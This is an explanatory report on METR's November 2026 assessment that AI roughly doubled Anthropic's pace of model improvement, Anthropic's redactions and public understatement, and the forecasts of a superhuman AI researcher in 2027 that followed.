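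The values of r also leave out a compute bottleneck. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the post they come from, accounting for it could bring them below one. Chan and colleagues treat compute as a separate obstacle and call the evidence on it mixed. They accept Whitfill and Wu's result that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

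They also concede that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, and that AI can replace that text with practice and automatic feedback more easily in coding than in biology. For tasks that are hard to automate, they have only a theoretical model, in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome the bottleneck. They have no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs, which can last three months or more. At ten times today's pace, a three-month run would span two and a half years' worth of progress at today's rate, so companies would need much shorter runs or ways to keep improving a model they had already trained.

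Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, also accept that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They therefore agree with Naam that the present loop is too weak, and disagree mainly about how much automation will strengthen it. If AI did all the research and its effective workforce grew in proportion to software efficiency, the two uncertain links in the economists' formula would multiply to one, leaving only r. Loop strength would then rise from between 0.1 and 0.6 to between 1.2 and 1.9 on Chan and colleagues' figures, or to below one if compute limits research as much as the critics fear.

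The paper suggests that governments consider making companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. Both calculations of loop strength lack this information. The paper also suggests preparing limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which GovAI's summary calls a speed limit.

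## November 2026: METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic

AI companies hold most of the data that could settle these disputes. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to a large part of its data, and METR published its conclusions on November 5. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main cause. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

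### What METR saw

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. thezvi quotes METR's list of what it received, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
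- figures on training compute and on past gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- the amount of code written and the money spent on running AI agents
- staff surveys, documents on research that AI had done by itself, and about fifteen interviews

The scores covered three recent, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express reports that they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR didn't ask to try the models and wasn't given the chance. METR did its own analysis of the scores, which Anthropic had produced.

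Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data, and the interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics. METR began a planned check of how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic ended the check before METR reached a conclusion.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but it had no control over METR's methods or conclusions.

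### The measured rate

METR based its measured result on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

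The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not, for instance, the choice of which models to include. An index like AECI estimates both the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulty from the same test results, so it depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If an analyst assumes the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty, a new model that solves a few more of them gains more points, and recent progress looks faster.

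When METR varied this assumption, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The past year therefore brought somewhere between 13 months and almost three years of progress at the old pace. The benchmark scores alone don't rule out a very small acceleration.

METR got a lower ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction and the ratio of 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading but wouldn't count against the 1.9.

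| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 (1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising) |

The unreleased models also affect the estimate. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models in METR's data. These models also help show whether the steeper slope was more than a single jump, which was unclear in the spring because the slope depended heavily on Claude Mythos Preview. thezvi thinks the single-jump explanation is still defensible using only public models, but not once the internal ones are added.

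Unreleased models have no release date, so METR needed another way to date them. Brinsa reports that METR used the day most Anthropic employees could start using a model. This is reasonable as long as the older models get comparable dates. If an analyst dated old models by public release and new ones by internal use, the recent slope would be too steep. For example, a two-month error would raise the rate from about 1.6 (23 months of progress in 14 months) to about 1.9 (23 months of progress in 12).

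The estimate also depends on METR's choice of baseline, March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a company that falls behind and then catches up can double its pace without exceeding its competitors' fastest pace. The industry as a whole wasn't slow during the baseline period, however. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier had sped up by about 90% in April 2024, a month after the baseline begins.

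The ratio of 1.9 is also an average over roughly a year, so the pace may have been higher by the end of that year. METR says its estimate could be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

### The overall judgement

METR's estimate of about 2 is a judgement based on all the evidence it saw, including what Anthropic removed, rather than the 1.9 rounded up. It applies to October 2026 and to "well-specified tasks". METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

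uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes METR's account of how it reached this view. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely in advance. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so doubling the pace would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but some disagreement remained within the team.

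METR's initial scepticism makes its conclusion somewhat more credible, since the evidence had to change people's minds. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but readers can't tell how much stronger it is.

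### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It had Anthropic's compute figures for many kinds of training, and its full report estimated how much compute, data and algorithms had each contributed. This counts against one explanation people had offered for Mythos Preview's jump, that it used an unusually large amount of training compute.

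METR's finding concerns only the growth rate. Training compute may have kept growing, and contributing to progress, at the same rate as before. If so, the acceleration would have to come from software, which must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

Ruling out training compute doesn't establish that AI was responsible, because hiring people or buying more chips for experiments can also speed up a company's software research. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, according to Brinsa. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI's help they now test many more. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

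METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The 80% therefore applies to the pace in October 2026, not to all the extra progress over the past year.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, then AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. The pace would have risen from 1 to 2, with 0.8 of that increase due to AI, so it would be 1.2 without AI. The next table applies the same calculation, which is not METR's, to the other rates that METR considers plausible.

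| Overall pace relative to the past | Pace without AI | Pace relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

If AI's share is still 80%, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one for AI alone to have doubled the pace.

AI helps mostly by assisting researchers. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers nevertheless described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions could come soon.

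METR also looked for anything that might halt this progress within the next 12 months. It found no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The published report does little to settle the dispute over automated research, which is mainly about compute for experiments, because Anthropic removed the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

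### The twelvefold estimate

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People voted with emoji reactions, which takes little thought, and as Infobae explains, individual improvements don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

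Even if the labour uplift of 12 is correct, it could imply very different rates of progress. Redwood Research's formula converts it to an overall multiplier of about 3, although the formula is meant for smaller speed-ups. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40. If progress is a fixed power of uplift, as assumed before, Anthropic's estimate implies that an uplift of 12 multiplies the pace by only 1.6.

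METR describes the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with a much smaller or larger effect. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling the pace requires an uplift of 5.3, so staff could have overestimated their productivity by more than a factor of two and the company's pace could still have doubled.

### Beyond well-specified tasks

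AECI mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, which are also the easiest tasks to train models on. Progress on them could be faster than on open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction. METR acknowledges that it may therefore be overestimating the acceleration. It also mentions evidence that it may be underestimating it, because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

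Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of difficult tasks, which makes the newest models' capabilities harder to measure. METR has the same problem with its own tests of publicly available models. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

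The assessment covers only Anthropic. Competitors may use AI differently or have had a faster baseline, and the ratio of 1.4 with all developers included is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace. But METR saw unreleased models only at Anthropic. If other companies' unreleased models are also well ahead of their public ones, estimates of the industry's pace based on released models will be out of date.

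### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic had discussed the same question in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version, which METR was allowed to read. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

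METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. This criticism seems fair. The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between a central estimate of 1.97 and one of 2.03 has no practical importance, but a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was clearly below its threshold.

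Despite the understatement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But it said it was plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

When METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May, it recommended that Anthropic publish evidence that would reveal a speedup in progress sooner. By August Anthropic had such evidence, but the public couldn't see what it implied.

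### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a doubled pace of progress linked to AI. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The case depends on how strictly one reads the policy. Anthropic requires double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and METR's central figures imply only about 1.7 times that pace. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help, which is harder to achieve if METR's baseline years were slow. However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and the link to AI only has to be plausible. Cotra's reading is reasonable because the pace is already near 2 and there is no apparent bottleneck, but METR's numbers also allow other readings.

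Anthropic hadn't accepted this conclusion in its November share-offering statement. According to Inc. Russia, the company wrote that it hadn't classified any model as past the threshold and was still studying the data. It also promised to keep people involved in developing AI even if full automation became technically possible, and was considering writing this promise into its policy.

Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a more general warning from the statement that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". A threshold that allows Anthropic to act on a forecast is supposed to prevent this, but it can't if the company is still analysing the data when the acceleration happens.

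Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for carrying out the policy, responded to METR on the day of publication. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also promised, in the full statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood in relation to the policy.

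### The missing evidence

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

This is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding measurements. A competitor that knows how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving learns little about how to improve its own, and outsiders would need such figures to check the attribution to AI. METR notes, though, that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information, so methods and measurements may not always be easy to separate.

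Brinsa argues that the delay before disclosure matters as much as the missing details. If a model already helps to build its successor while the public knows only about the previous generation, oversight would be most useful during that delay. METR's assessment shortened the delay for Anthropic's newest models, but the public received a conclusion without most of the evidence.

thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having on these terms, and praised Anthropic for allowing it. He also endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena the company to obtain the full version. This would let lawmakers examine the evidence without handing it to Anthropic's competitors, provided that Congress kept it confidential.

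METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, given how much depends on the answer. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

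## November 2026: what forecasters projected from a doubled pace

METR's assessment described how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026, and within days several forecasters tried to project where that pace would lead. They first had to infer how much AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers, then judge whether that help would keep growing.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

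Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In an essay published the next day, she reversed the usual calculation by starting from the doubled pace and asking how productive the researchers must be to achieve it.

If training compute contributes at its old rate, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift is the square of the software multiplier, or about 4 to 9.

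More generally,

labour uplift = [(overall multiplier − (1 − s)) ÷ s]^(1/a)

where s is software's share of baseline progress and a is the exponent on labour, 0.5 in Cotra's version. The next table gives the uplift needed to double the overall pace under other assumptions from earlier in the debate.

| Software's share of baseline progress | Software multiplier needed | Uplift if a is 0.7 | Uplift if a is 0.5 | Uplift if a is 0.3 |
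|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 12 | 65 |
| 1/2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 39 |
| 2/3 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |

The exponent matters more than the share. With a share of one half and an exponent of 0.3, the answer is 39, almost the same as the 40 that Anthropic gave in April. Assumptions like these would explain Anthropic's figure, but they would also mean experiments limit research much more than Cotra assumes.

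Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while Anthropic's human staff grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's help has to increase just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that the necessary uplift after several months is about 10, though she thinks it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

Kwa's equation for software progress gives a rough check. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year but has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. It would now be about 2.3 times as high as it would have been at the old pace. If β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.3, the required uplift rises from 6.3 to 10. If β is 0.6, near the middle of Kwa's range, it rises to 17. If the fast progress has lasted only three months, a β of 0.6 gives 10.

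Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. The match adds little support, because reasonable assumptions give anything from 4 to 65 even before the last step, and METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence.

An uplift of 10 would be extraordinary. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research that much no matter how many people it hired.

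### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra's forecast assumes that this speed-up compounds, as faster researchers build better AI sooner, which makes them faster still. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

The word "naively" is important because the extrapolation holds only if the acceleration compounds, and it starts from an uplift that Cotra herself considers very uncertain. According to Mother Jones, she also agreed that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

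In the staff polls, reported uplift doubled from about 6 to 12 within a few months, which suggests how quickly the speed-up might be compounding. If labour uplift keeps doubling every four months, it would rise eightfold over a year. Assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of software progress would rise only 2.8-fold, from 3 times its old level to 8.5 times. If software supplies half of baseline progress, adding the contribution of training compute gives about 3.1 years of progress in the year, or less if ideas get harder to find.

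Three years of progress is roughly the advance from ChatGPT, released in late 2022, to GPT-5.2, released in late 2025. A second advance of that size might produce superintelligence, but the calculation doesn't show that it would. To fit ten years of progress into the year, an overall pace starting at 2 would have to double about every three months. Cotra's naive conclusion therefore requires either that superintelligence is about three years away at the ordinary pace, or that the speed-up compounds much faster than the staff's estimates suggest.

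The pace could also settle at double if the feedback loop is weaker. In the core model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop strength of 0.6 eventually makes software improve 2.5 times as fast, and a strength of two thirds makes it improve 3 times as fast. Either could double the overall pace without raising it any further. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, the loop is probably stronger than Naam estimated in September, but its strength may not have passed one.

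### The AI Futures Project's update

On November 10 Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

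From METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, they estimate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2, as before). Splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, also about 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Redwood Research's formula, that productivity gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and employees would have to be about 3.7 times as productive to speed it up by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

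The forecasters describe this acceleration as five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which reaches it in about April 2027. The lead depends on how the scenario's numbers are converted. Its superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 with a software multiplier of 5, which is an overall multiplier of 3 if software supplies half of progress. By that conversion, the scenario would pass 1.7 before March, and the lead would be shorter than five months. Allowing for diminishing returns could make the lead longer, because maintaining a faster pace for months takes more help from AI than reaching it briefly.

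The lead also concerns only how much AI speeds up research. In August the same group had estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions, which cover benchmarks, compute, revenue and similar quantities, was 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 80%, those predictions would be almost four months behind schedule by November. The two findings can both be true because they measure different things.

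### Six ways to date the superhuman researcher

Lifland and colleagues used five simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the AI Futures Model.

| Method | What it starts from | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
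| Automation levels | Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at different levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | How much each ECI point adds to AI's help with software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | An assumed software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match the multiplier of 1.7 | February 2027 |

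The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration from automation, until AI's judgement is good enough for an SAR. The resulting date is July or September, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs. Much of the change in the forecast therefore depends only on the faster pace already observed.

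The labour uplift method extends the staff's estimates exponentially and gives the latest date. It too leaves out further speed-up from automation. Lifland and colleagues think exponential growth may be too conservative an assumption and the self-reports may be too high, in which case the two errors would partly cancel.

For the automation levels, the group extended Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI does at each level of independence. The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through these points reaches 100% around November 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches 90% in early January 2027. Todd made a similar extrapolation, quoted by Zvi, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it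 by the end of the year. Even 100% on this measure would fall short of an SAR if AI still needed people to set its direction.

The fourth method is based on the inference that each recent ECI point increased AI's help by a larger factor than earlier points did. To illustrate with invented percentages, if a point used to add 3% and now adds 6%, a straight-line extrapolation would have later points adding 9%. Twenty points would then multiply AI's help by 5.6, compared with 3.2 if each kept adding 6%. The method gives December 2027 if the staff's reported uplift is accurate. It gives July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, because the whole speed-up then happened in less time.

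Davidson's toy model puts superintelligence about a year away if a software intelligence explosion happens. An SAR would have to come first, so it would arrive in 2027. The model estimates how fast such an explosion might go but provides no evidence that one will occur.

The last method uses the AI Futures Model and its distributions of inputs but keeps only the simulations in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of these simulations reach an SAR by February 2027. This is earlier than the research taste method's date because the simulations usually have better AI judgement in September 2026, about as good as a median human researcher's in the middle case, and because they include further acceleration from automation.

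These simulations are also unusual, because the original model made a multiplier of 1.7 so unlikely. Many of them reach it through very sudden growth. When Lifland and colleagues also require a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast date moves later despite the earlier speed-up, because a higher starting point means that AI's contribution grew less steeply on its way to 1.7.

Small differences in how much AI was helping in May, which nobody measured precisely, can move the forecast by months. If the multiplier rose from 1.05 to 1.7 in six months, AI's contribution grew 14-fold, from 0.05 to 0.7, doubling about every 1.6 months. If it rose from 1.2 to 1.7, the contribution grew 3.5-fold, doubling about every 3.3 months. If those rates continued, the multiplier would reach 10 after about six more months in the first case and about a year in the second.

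The filtered date also assumes that the model was basically right and that reality followed one of its less likely paths. The surprise could instead mean that the model is flawed. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to its inputs and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Their own forecast for 2027 as a whole is less extreme than the filtered median.

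Most of the methods give 2027, but they share much of their evidence. Three of them use Anthropic's surveys, task ratings or capability scores, and the filtered model and the research taste method have the same underlying structure. If Anthropic's pace has not really doubled, or if AI caused much less of the increase than METR thinks, several of the dates would move later.

### Three illustrative trajectories

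The following three trajectories are illustrations, not forecasts, of how much depends on what happens after the measurement. Each starts at 1.7 in November 2026, lasts three years, and assumes that without AI the company would progress at its old pace. In the first, the rate stays constant. In the second, it rises smoothly, doubling every year. In the third, it rises the same way until it reaches 4, where a shortage of compute for experiments might hold it.

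| Assumption | Years of progress, first year | Second year | Third year | Total | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Doubling every year | 2.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| Doubling every year, capped at 4 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

The second total is 1.7 × (2³ − 1) ÷ ln 2. In the third, the rate reaches 4 after almost 15 months, by which time 3.3 years of progress have accumulated. It then stays at 4, which adds 7.1 years over the rest of the period. If a year of progress means a tenfold increase in effective compute, the highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of about 10¹² in effective compute. The doubling time is also a strong assumption. If the rate doubled every six months without a cap, the total would be about 77 years.

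The three paths are hard to tell apart in the first year, however. The capped and uncapped paths are identical until early 2028, so a measurement in November 2027 would find an average rate of 2.5 for both, compared with 1.7 if the pace had stayed constant. Both rates are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so another assessment with the same precision might not show whether progress was accelerating.

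The choice of path also affects the dates of near milestones less than those of distant ones. If an SAR were three years of ordinary progress away, it would arrive around August 2028 at the constant rate and January 2028 on either rising path. The forecasts of an SAR in 2027 therefore imply that it is less than three years of ordinary progress away, or that the rate will rise by more than it does on these paths.

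### Christiano, Mowshowitz and slower forecasts

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, assuming nobody slows down, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

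Christiano bases his forecast partly on a comparison with mathematics. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI-driven advances in mathematics during October surpassed those of the previous decade, and asks what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, this is why Christiano expects much faster capability gains within a year or two.

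Christiano acknowledges an obvious weakness in the analogy. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute. Unlike a proof, a new training method may need a large training run to check. But he points out that AI companies are investing far more in automating their own research. He also sees no evidence that progress will slow within the next four years, although he accepts that the current pace can't last indefinitely.

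His interview with Patel also covered why revenue growth was slowing if the pace of AI progress had doubled. The AI Futures Project had assumed in August that the leading company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so a faster pace should have meant faster revenue growth. One possible answer is that METR's figure relied on unreleased models, which bring in no revenue until customers can use them. Another is that gains on well-specified tests are worth less to customers than earlier gains were.

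Zvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are wrongly treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Past observations are noisy, and small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates greatly change the projected dates. He changed his forecast only a little after METR's assessment because he already believed what AI companies were reporting. He notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

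Zvi also reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate was well above that range, but it applies mainly to tasks that are easy to check, so it doesn't refute his reason for caution in the spring, which was AI's poor judgement about experiments.

These forecasters are not independent. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her model, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Mother Jones describes the field as a small world, noting for example that Cotra and Christiano are married. It also reports that most people in that world still think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

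Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which predates METR's assessment, forecasts slower progress: a 25% chance by 2027 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% is for a more demanding milestone before 2028.

The author expects such AI fairly soon, mainly because time horizons are growing. It could be delayed if a compute shortage around 2028 slows progress more than expected, if improvement is harder near the top of the human range, where training data are scarcer, or if AI continues to lack a good way to learn on the job. Astral Codex Ten calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in this forecast, because nobody knows how research proceeds when there is far more talent than compute. METR's assessment only partly fills that gap, because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks.

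The panels METR surveyed in August 2025 were also more sceptical that a threefold pace would last two years, giving it median probabilities of 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both rising trajectories above would meet that threshold by November 2028, with averages of 3.7 and 3.2, but the constant one would not. The panels answered more than a year before METR's assessment, so their medians show how unexpected a sustained rise would have been then, but are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

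### Task lengths in real work

In November, OpenAI published two sets of data that bear on whether these forecasts apply beyond Anthropic. One was on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models barely improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2 and further in the next internal model.

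Zvi takes this as more evidence that progress is accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Perplexity also reflects only the first stage of training. During the flat years, OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages, such as teaching models to reason, so the steep recent gains don't show how much the overall pace changed or whether AI caused the change.

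The other set concerned how often AI completes real research tasks, and Naam used it to challenge the short forecasts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do inside AI companies. He finds that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

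Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's time horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies lengths of about nine and six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. Naam accepts that METR expected some gap, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. He attributes the gap partly to benchmarks needing tasks that a computer can grade, which excludes much of the messiness of ordinary work.

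A constant gap would matter little to a forecast, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. The length of tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend would imply.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that this conclusion depends on the success rate. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough calculation can convert these figures into time horizons by assuming that success declines with task length along the usual S-shaped curve and using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

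| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At 80% success, task length barely grew, as Naam argues. At 50%, it doubled about every five months, faster than METR's older seven-month trend but slower than the recent one. The calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% lengths are far below the range of tasks OpenAI reported, so the agreement with Naam's 16 minutes may be partly luck. The calculation still shows how AI can improve quickly at long tasks while failing many short ones, perhaps because instructions are ambiguous or tools break.

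The relevant success rate depends on how people use the AI. A researcher who checks the results can benefit greatly from an agent that finishes half of its longer tasks, especially when running several agents at once. METR understands that AI speeds up Anthropic mostly through this kind of assistance, so Naam's data don't contradict a doubled pace. They are stronger evidence against an SAR in 2027, because such an AI must do the whole job with nobody catching its failures.

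The detailed results at OpenAI also show that automation is uneven across tasks. Agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Forecasts that treat AI's help as one smoothly rising number omit this variation, but the least automated tasks may determine how long people remain necessary.

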